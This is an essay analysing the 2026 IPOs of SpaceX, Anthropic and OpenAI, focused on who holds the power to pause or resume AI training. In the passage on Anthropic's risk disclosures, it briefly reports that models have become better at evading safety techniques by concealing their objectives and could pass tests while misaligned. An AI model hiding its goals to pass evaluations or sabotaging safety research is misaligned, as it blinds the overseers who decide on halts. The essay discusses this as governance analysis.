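SpaceX put a mission statement near the front of its prospectus, the part of the S-1 written for investors. The summary opens with a quotation from Elon Musk about the promise of a future in space, followed by the mission, according to Rubble Villager, who translated the summary into Chinese. SpaceX wants to help people live on more than one planet, explain the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", as quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*.

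SpaceX told investors to expect no dividends in the foreseeable future. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted by City AM, warned that profits from the Starlink satellite business "may be squandered on sending people to Mars". Alongside its mission, SpaceX also gave investors a more conventional reason to buy, as it claimed an enormous sales opportunity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*).

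Musk can use his votes to support SpaceX's mission, and his pay gives him a reason to, since 1 billion shares depend partly on a Mars colony. The mission has not yet been seriously tested since the company went public. Revenue grew by about a third in 2025, but losses grew too, according to Fortune (2026), so the company has had no large profit to divide between Mars and its shareholders. A training halt might not create a conflict between mission and profit. xAI's mission before the merger was to understand the universe, and Musk could easily treat that as a reason to train larger models.

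Anthropic's mission is the only one of the five that refers directly to the danger of the product. On its IPO website, Anthropic offered a founders' letter and quoted the founders' belief that AI could cure major diseases and speed up economic growth "if managed well". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Unlike Google's motto, this purpose is in the charter, and Anthropic's trust and founders' share give it further support.

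Anthropic's warnings to investors were unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 for Meta, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that no insurer could cover a disaster. These warnings help protect Anthropic against investors who later claim they did not know the risks. They do much less for everyone else, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) makes the same complaint about the whole filing.

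Anthropic faced its first big test before it listed, when it refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It kept these limits a year after Google dropped its weapons pledge. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive away customers however it ended.

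Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow down on its own. Amodei made a much stronger promise on the day of the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

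The six-week delay went further than Mowshowitz's reading had suggested, because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals, but "as long as is necessary" could require a much longer one. Amodei's listing-day comparison also had Anthropic still speeding up, though by less than it could. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he compared the company to a driver who could suddenly go 200 miles an hour instead of 60 and chose to go 90.

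### What voting control protected

Voting control seems to have protected the founders' freedom. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg kept their power through falls in the share price and years of complaints, while Dickerson lost his job as Etsy's chief executive two years after the IPO. But Etsy was much smaller and less profitable than Google or Facebook, and Dickerson was a hired manager rather than a founder. Etsy's investors might have been more patient if the business had been doing better.

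Even a solid profit may not protect a chief executive who lacks the votes. John Mackey, the co-founder and chief executive of the grocery chain Whole Foods, argued that companies should serve a higher purpose than profit, and the chain made a profit of about $500 million in its 2016 financial year. But it had one vote per share, and sales at its existing stores were falling. An activist fund, Jana Partners, revealed a stake of almost 9% in April 2017, and in June Whole Foods agreed to sell itself to Amazon.

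Founders' voting control did not reliably protect their companies' stated missions. When Brin wanted to leave China and Zuckerberg wanted to spend more on security, they did not have to persuade other shareholders. That control also left the founders free to change their minds. Zuckerberg replaced Facebook's mission himself, and Google's founders let the company drop its weapons pledge.

The cost of keeping a promise explains more about whether it lasted than its wording does. Google has refused to forecast its earnings for 22 years, at very little cost. It began charging for product listings when they could bring in a lot of money, and it dropped the weapons pledge when defense contracts were attractive and rivals were competing for them. That pledge was at least as specific as the promise about earnings guidance, so clear wording was not enough to save it. A promise to halt training would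 cost far more to keep than any of these.

Companies can also weaken their promises without any pressure from public shareholders. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how Anthropic loosened its safety framework while it was still private and its valuation was rising. Employees had compared the policy to tying the company to a mast, but from the beginning the framework had included a clause that let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

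Founders who worry about changing their minds can give someone else the power to hold them to the mission. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg never did this, but Anthropic's founders gave trustees the right to elect most of the board.

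## Anthropic's board after its listing

Public shareholders have almost no say in whether Anthropic pauses. The trustees who elect most of its board can't order a pause themselves, and nine months before it listed, the company dropped its pledge to halt training. The decision rests mainly with Dario Amodei, the chief executive. He and the other six founders hold enough votes to slow the company down, or refuse to, without fearing a shareholder revolt.

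### The offering

Anthropic's shares were sold at $83 each and closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading. According to Anthropic (2026), the banks then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which increased the sale from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion, and the company received $91.6 billion of that. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, also at $83 each.

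Estimates of Anthropic's market value depend more on the date used than on which shares are counted. The valuation of about $1.5 trillion in Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, implies about 18 billion shares. Those shares were worth about $1.76 trillion at the first close and $2.3 trillion at the $126 close on 4 December. The company issued about 1.4 billion new shares in the public and private sales, and leaving them out would lower the value at the offer price by about $118 billion.

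### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
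| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust holds the Class T share, which lets it elect four directors without a vote from any other shareholder. The general vote fills the other three seats and settles most other questions. The founders' Class F shares carry 50.1% of that vote, so their candidate for any of the three seats would win even if every Class A shareholder voted for a rival. Anthropic can't dilute this majority by issuing more shares.

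Anthropic's seven founders can give away almost all of their stock and keep a majority of the general vote. Mark Zuckerberg would lose his majority at Meta if he sold enough of his. Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and together they own about 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave the seven with less than 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the general vote.

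The pledge also weakens a financial reason to avoid a pause. At $126 a share, a 20% fall costs each founder about $6 billion on paper. After the gifts, the same fall would cost each founder about $1.2 billion, and the recipients would bear the rest. A founder may also keep the votes attached to donated shares. Amodei already votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

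Unless most of the founders agree on how to cast the Class F votes, those votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If the founders deadlocked over a director who wanted to end a training halt, and 60% of Class A votes supported that director, the Class F votes would also split 60–40 and the director would win. The Class F share disappears if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors, but the trust would keep its four.

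### Who could order a pause, or undo one

| | Order a pause | End or prevent one | Replace the people who decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes, unless the board overrules him | Only his own managers |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Can dismiss the chief executive |
| Trust | No | No | Can remove the four directors it elects |
| Founders' company | No | No | Can replace the other three directors |
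| Founders and employees together | No | No | Can overrule the trust |
| Public shareholders | No | No | Only if the founders are deadlocked |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so its power is indirect. If the trustees want a training halt and Amodei refuses, they can advise him and the board. If that fails, they can replace their four directors with people who share their view. Four of the seven votes are enough to order the halt and to dismiss a chief executive who won't carry it out.

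*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October 2026 one of the four board seats filled by the trust had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors elected by the trust and three others, including Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could therefore have blocked a halt if the board split 3–3, but he probably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal.

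Filling the empty seat would solve this, but the trustees can fill only three of the trust's four seats on their own. The other requires additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders can't do this alone, since their share gives them no say over the trust's directors. They would need the votes of the employees' Class E shares, which count only on a few matters that Popular AI describes as specified protections. Presumably these include changes to the trust's powers, so the founders and employees could together rewrite its rules or take away its right to elect directors. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate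 issues.

Before the listing, investors seem to have held this power. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them had what it called a "kill switch". loops found no such provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published. If the listing did move this power from investors to founders and staff, shareholders lost their most obvious way to remove trustees who insisted on a long program halt.

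Employees might also oppose a board that halted development. They own stock that a halt could make nearly worthless, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff quickly defeated a board that was acting within its legal powers. But many people joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might refuse to help the founders remove a trust that was working as intended.

The trustees could also be the ones who want to resume training. If Amodei ordered a halt and four directors thought it a mistake, they could dismiss him, and the holders of the founders' three seats could not outvote them. This seems unlikely, because the trustees have no financial stake. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew indefinitely.

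None of the four current trustees is mainly an AI safety researcher. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke headed the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. If he is right, the trustees could probably tell if a chief executive was hiding a failed test, but might defer to him on whether the failure justified a six-month halt.

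### What public shareholders can still do

Public shareholders can sell their shares, and they can sue if Anthropic misled them, but their votes give them much less influence. Amazon, Google and the other holders of Class N own about a third of the company, which leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares. The 1.1 billion shares sold in the IPO carry roughly 5% of the general vote.

A shareholder could also try to enforce the trust agreement, for example if the trustees ignored its rules on choosing directors. Sharma explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and keep that stake until the case ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. Ten percent of Class A would be up to 1.2 billion shares, which is more than Anthropic sold in the IPO and would have cost about $150 billion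 on 4 December. Nobody who first bought in the IPO can meet the one-year requirement before November 2027. Amazon and Google's Class N shares can't count towards the 10% because they have no votes.

The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can all enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold, but they are also the parties most likely to have broken it or agreed to ignore it.

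Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty if together they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Such a suit could challenge a training halt for neglecting shareholders' money or a release for neglecting the public. Either would be hard to win, because the law protects these decisions much as the business judgment rule does. A board that halted training because of a failed safety test would be in an even stronger position than Alphabet's board, since it could openly cite public safety as a reason. But people who own no shares can't enforce the duty, even if a model harms them.

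### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may hold models back. Before each release, a group called the Frontier Red Team examines the model for abilities that could help cyberattackers, Sharma reports. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this process. The warning lets Anthropic delay a release without surprising investors, but it doesn't require the company to do so.

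Anthropic was more open about the dangers. It acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern about existential risk, according to Nolan. It warned that AI systems acting on their own could cause harm at scale. Its models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

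That last warning complicates a policy of deciding case by case. A failed test gives the board a reason to halt training, but a model that conceals its objectives may pass, and the board would then not have that reason.

The warning about competition, by contrast, is a reason not to pause. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to build better models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. But Anthropic told investors that Claude performs a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. Anthropic might therefore most need to halt the same activity that it says its business depends on.

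Anthropic has promised to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, a figure from the October filing. Leases are only part of the total, which Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion and Zinner, using the final prospectus, at roughly $900 billion. Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026.

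Anthropic can nevertheless afford a pause for now. It had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales after fees. The total is three and a half times the $70.7 billion committed for the first year. Even a program halt that ended all sales would probably not exhaust the cash within a year, though Anthropic would also have to pay staff and other bills. The later commitments are the bigger problem. At the first year's rate, Anthropic would need almost 12 years to pay the remaining $830 billion, so if the contracts are shorter than that, the yearly bill has to rise.

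Some of Anthropic's suppliers have more influence through their contracts than through their shares. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. According to Zinner, $10 billion of Google's promised financing remained after it bought shares in November, still subject to conditions. If a delayed release made Anthropic miss a revenue target, it might lose some of this money. AMD has agreed to buy up to another $2.5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and deploys its chips, so a long training halt could delay that money too.

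Broadcom's financing would make a halt easier for Anthropic to survive but more expensive. Anthropic could borrow up to $42 billion for chip rent through notes at 9%, with the interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If it borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for two years, it would owe about $50 billion. Zinner notes that the existence of such contracts doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

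### From a pledge to an option

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in September 2023. It committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. The version of February 2026 dropped that pledge. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead.

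Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report's assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans for training or release can go ahead. If Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the danger other developers already create, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

Suppose Anthropic estimates that other companies' models create a 5% chance of a major disaster over the next year, and that its own new model would raise this to 5.2%. Under the old policy, the company had to halt training if its own safeguards weren't good enough. Now it can argue that the extra 0.2 percentage points are acceptable. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if ten of them each add 0.2 points, the chance of a disaster rises to about 7%.

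The approval rule gives the trustees their only direct vote on a model. If they refused, Anthropic would have to stop, find a different justification or change the policy. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets these approvals before it goes ahead, and what happens if management, the board and the trust disagree. The rule also applies only when the argument about rivals is central, so the executives could avoid it by relying on a different argument.

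In June 2026, Anthropic published a statement in favor of an option to slow AI development. It filed confidentially for its IPO the same month. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that it is a mistake to call this hypocrisy, because Anthropic had made a real sacrifice for one of its safety positions that spring. The essay focuses more on who would keep the authority to stop the next model once the company was public, and whether anyone outside would notice if they used it.

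The essay's example is the government's order in June that Anthropic withdraw two models. From outside, the withdrawal looked much like a voluntary pause. But the order removed models that were already on sale, whereas the pause proposed in the essay would stop the next model before its release. Anthropic's old pledge would have done that by halting training. An option to slow down doesn't require anything until someone decides to use it, and Anthropic's leaders mostly want to use it together with other developers.

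### Whether anything binds the company

Critics of the filing object that Anthropic described the danger at length without accepting any new limit on its own conduct. Sharma, who is more sympathetic, considers the trust's right to elect a majority of the board a substantial power. He thinks companies should also specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work resumes. He would require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, and he wants clear consequences for executives who bypass the rules.

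Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but to take the other steps in its plan for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. Despite the November delay, he may well be right about long pauses, because Amodei later said that Anthropic should not stop alone.

Anthropic's defense is partly commercial. Its leaders have long argued that safety helps it sell, since businesses want models that behave predictably. Daniela Amodei has compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker releasing crash-test results. This is a good argument for testing a model before release but a weaker one for halting training, because customers pay for models they can use today and get little from one that Anthropic decides not to build. Customers who value safety may still leave for a better product. Revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz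 connects the slowdown to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's.

The company's other defense, its structure, is stronger. No activist fund can do to Anthropic what ValueAct did to Microsoft, and no bidder can buy the company while the founders refuse to sell. Public investors accepted this when they bought shares at a price above the range Anthropic first proposed. But the structure protects whatever the founders decide. If they want to keep training after a failed test, outside shareholders who would prefer a halt are just as powerless, and the public has to rely on trustees whom the founders and employees can overrule.

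## OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, about a year after it filed. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, whose directors have more legal freedom than Anthropic's to delay a dangerous model. But OpenAI has less money than Anthropic to fund itself through a long pause, and its staff and suppliers have already forced its board to back down once.

### The filing and the delay

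OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an IPO. It had not chosen a date, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI did not name those plans. Either a long training halt or more years of heavy losses would fit the description. In April, Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had made the case for listing by saying that public markets were much bigger than private ones.

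By late June the plan for an autumn listing was slipping. Advisers told Sam Altman that he could wait until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation or list sooner for less, and he refused to accept less, according to Quartz (2026). The Decoder lists the advisers' worries as volatile technology shares, SpaceX's weak performance after its IPO, OpenAI's losses and stalled ChatGPT user growth. Friar also doubted that OpenAI could meet the reporting standards of a public company, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*.

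Altman gave a different reason on 11 September, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) wondered whether fears about the future were easier to discuss than present concerns.

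Both explanations may be true. The price was less of an obstacle by September, because private investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). But OpenAI was still losing a lot of money, and Anthropic went ahead with its own listing despite the same public alarm.

OpenAI turned to private investors instead but struggled to persuade them. It lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion and cut the amount from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, which it has not finished raising, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Reports of the amount raised so far range from about $11 billion, in Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), to $15 billion, in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion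 Valuation* (2026). Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026) notes that OpenAI may regret the delay if it needs cash next year.

### Who controls the board

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business through special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments. Attorneys general supervise charities, and Delaware's represents the foundation's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

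OpenAI has committed that on safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". A director who votes to delay a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to argue that the delay will eventually benefit shareholders financially. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance their company's mission with stockholders' financial interests.

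Under the rule, a director could still argue against a halt on the grounds that a less careful rival would take the lead, or that OpenAI needs the model's revenue to pursue its mission. The rule also may not cover a decision to sign more data center contracts, although those contracts could make a later halt much more expensive.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither state's terms mention halting training, but the committee oversees development and can demand "mitigation measures", which might include a training halt. The document that defines its powers more fully is not public.

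The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He was the only such director when the new structure took effect, and the terms required a second within a year. The Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but he returned within days.

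Dismissing Sam Altman again would be harder because it now takes the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Foundation could first replace directors who refused, but most of them would also be members of its own board.

### What would survive a listing

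OpenAI's October 2025 charter is public. The company may amend it before an IPO, and any new terms are in a filing that the public cannot yet read.

| Current term | After a listing |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints all directors | Continues as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | Continues unless the Foundation approves a change |
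| The safety committee can halt a release | Continues under the agreements with both states |
| Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote | Depends on the new charter |
| Firing the chief executive takes two-thirds of nonemployee directors | Depends on the new bylaws |
| Votes per share, and any special shares for executives or staff | Not yet public |

California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so a listing would not cancel it. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its Class N rights. That would give the state time to go to court, though it can't veto the change on its own.

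The other shareholders' power to remove directors is less of a threat to a pause than it looks. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the reorganization, explains that these shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation also chooses the replacements.

The votes would also be hard to get. The Foundation started with 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%. If neither bought more in the $122 billion funding round of March 2026, they now hold about 22% and 23%. With one vote per share, all the other shareholders together would have about 55%, so they would need Microsoft's support to reach two-thirds if the Foundation opposed them.

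### Private and public investors

Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's March funding round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Particle News. Together they account for 90% of the money. If OpenAI halted training for six months, Friar could explain the failed test to these private investors in confidence. They would have trouble selling their shares quickly, but they could refuse to invest again, demand a lower price for new shares or use whatever contractual rights they have.

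Some of OpenAI's investors also supply things it cannot do without, which gives them leverage that a mutual fund buying its shares on an exchange would not have. In 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to Microsoft's servers.

Public investors would know less about a halt than private investors would, but they could sell at once or sue over misleading statements. OpenAI already faces some of this pressure indirectly through SoftBank, an investor that answers to its own public shareholders. The Decoder reports that SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day on the news that OpenAI's IPO might slip to 2027.

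The timing of a pause matters more at a private company than at a public one. Between funding rounds, staff and customers can't see investors' reaction to the pause in a public share price. During a round, each investor can wait to sign until the company resumes development, and a company short of cash may have to end the pause. OpenAI has been in a round since September, so a long pause now would be expensive.

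A listing could reduce that dependence by raising a large sum at once. An IPO might raise $60 billion or more, according to a Reuters report cited by SiliconANGLE (2025). That would pay for a long release delay but not for years without new revenue. OpenAI had reportedly committed to $1.4 trillion of data center spending by 2033, according to Fortune (2026). Spread evenly over eight years, that is $175 billion a year, so $60 billion would cover about four months. IBTimes UK gives a lower figure of $600 billion for OpenAI's infrastructure plans, which would make the money last longer.

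The effect on staff is harder to predict. A daily share price would show them more clearly how much money a halt cost them. But once they could sell their shares, they could put some of their wealth elsewhere and would have less to lose from the next halt. Employees of a private company depend on occasional share sales, and a single board decision can stop one, as OpenAI's staff feared in 2023.

### The drift argument

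Hart and Zingales, the economists who want companies to consider what shareholders value besides money, also described how a listed company can lose its social mission, a process they call "amoral drift". A bidder offers a high price for the shares, planning to raise profits by dropping the company's costly commitments. Each small shareholder knows that one decision to sell won't change the outcome, so even those who care about the mission accept. If directors foresee such a bid, they drop the commitments themselves to keep control.

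OpenAI is well protected against shareholders taking control of its board, since someone who bought every share except the Foundation's still could not appoint a director. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. A young company cannot afford to pay cash for scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, so it pays partly in shares. The chapter calls the recipients "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as other shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

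OpenAI's record fits this argument well until the autumn of 2025, and less well since.

| Date | What happened | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, until then a pure nonprofit, created a business arm with capped profits for investors | Yes |
| November 2023 | Staff and Microsoft helped reverse Altman's dismissal, and most of the directors behind it left | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business | Yes |
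| October 2025 | OpenAI removed the profit caps, and Microsoft gained rights to any artificial general intelligence | Yes |
| October 2025 | The attorneys general secured the nonprofit's right to appoint directors and halt releases | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests | No |

The events of 2023 are the strongest evidence for the argument, but the chapter says it can only speculate about what caused them. It also asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever fully committed to putting safety first. If they were not, the company's later conduct was less of a departure from its original mission.

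What the attorneys general did is the best evidence that drift is not inevitable. The attorneys general had legal power over OpenAI only because it began as a charity, and they used that power to make the company keep part of what it had planned to give up. OpenAI's decision to shelve one model is weaker evidence. Staff and suppliers lost little from that decision, since OpenAI released a later model in November, and they would have much more reason to resist a halt to the program.

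All of OpenAI's drift from its mission happened without public shareholders, so staying private does not guarantee that a company will keep to its mission. A listing would add shareholders who want profit, but unlike Microsoft or the research staff, they could not withhold anything the company needs.

### How a halt would differ from one at Anthropic

The biggest difference before a release is that OpenAI has a committee that can stop the release directly, while Anthropic's trustees usually have to persuade or replace the directors. If OpenAI's committee ignored a serious warning for commercial reasons, an attorney general could also take the Foundation's directors to court. Anthropic has no charity above it for a state to supervise.

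Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation because they have no financial stake in the company they oversee. If the Foundation holds 22% of OpenAI, its shares are worth about $275 billion at the latest valuation, and a 20% fall would cost it $55 billion, more than twice the $25 billion it has promised to charitable work. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the reorganization. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. Its directors are legally required to ignore that money when they judge a model's safety, but it would be hard to prove in court that they had considered it.

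If a training halt lasted more than a few months, money would probably matter more than either structure. Anthropic has just raised more than $90 billion, while OpenAI is still trying to complete a much smaller round. Radar Digital puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI's directors could lawfully put the mission first and still need new investors before the halt ended.
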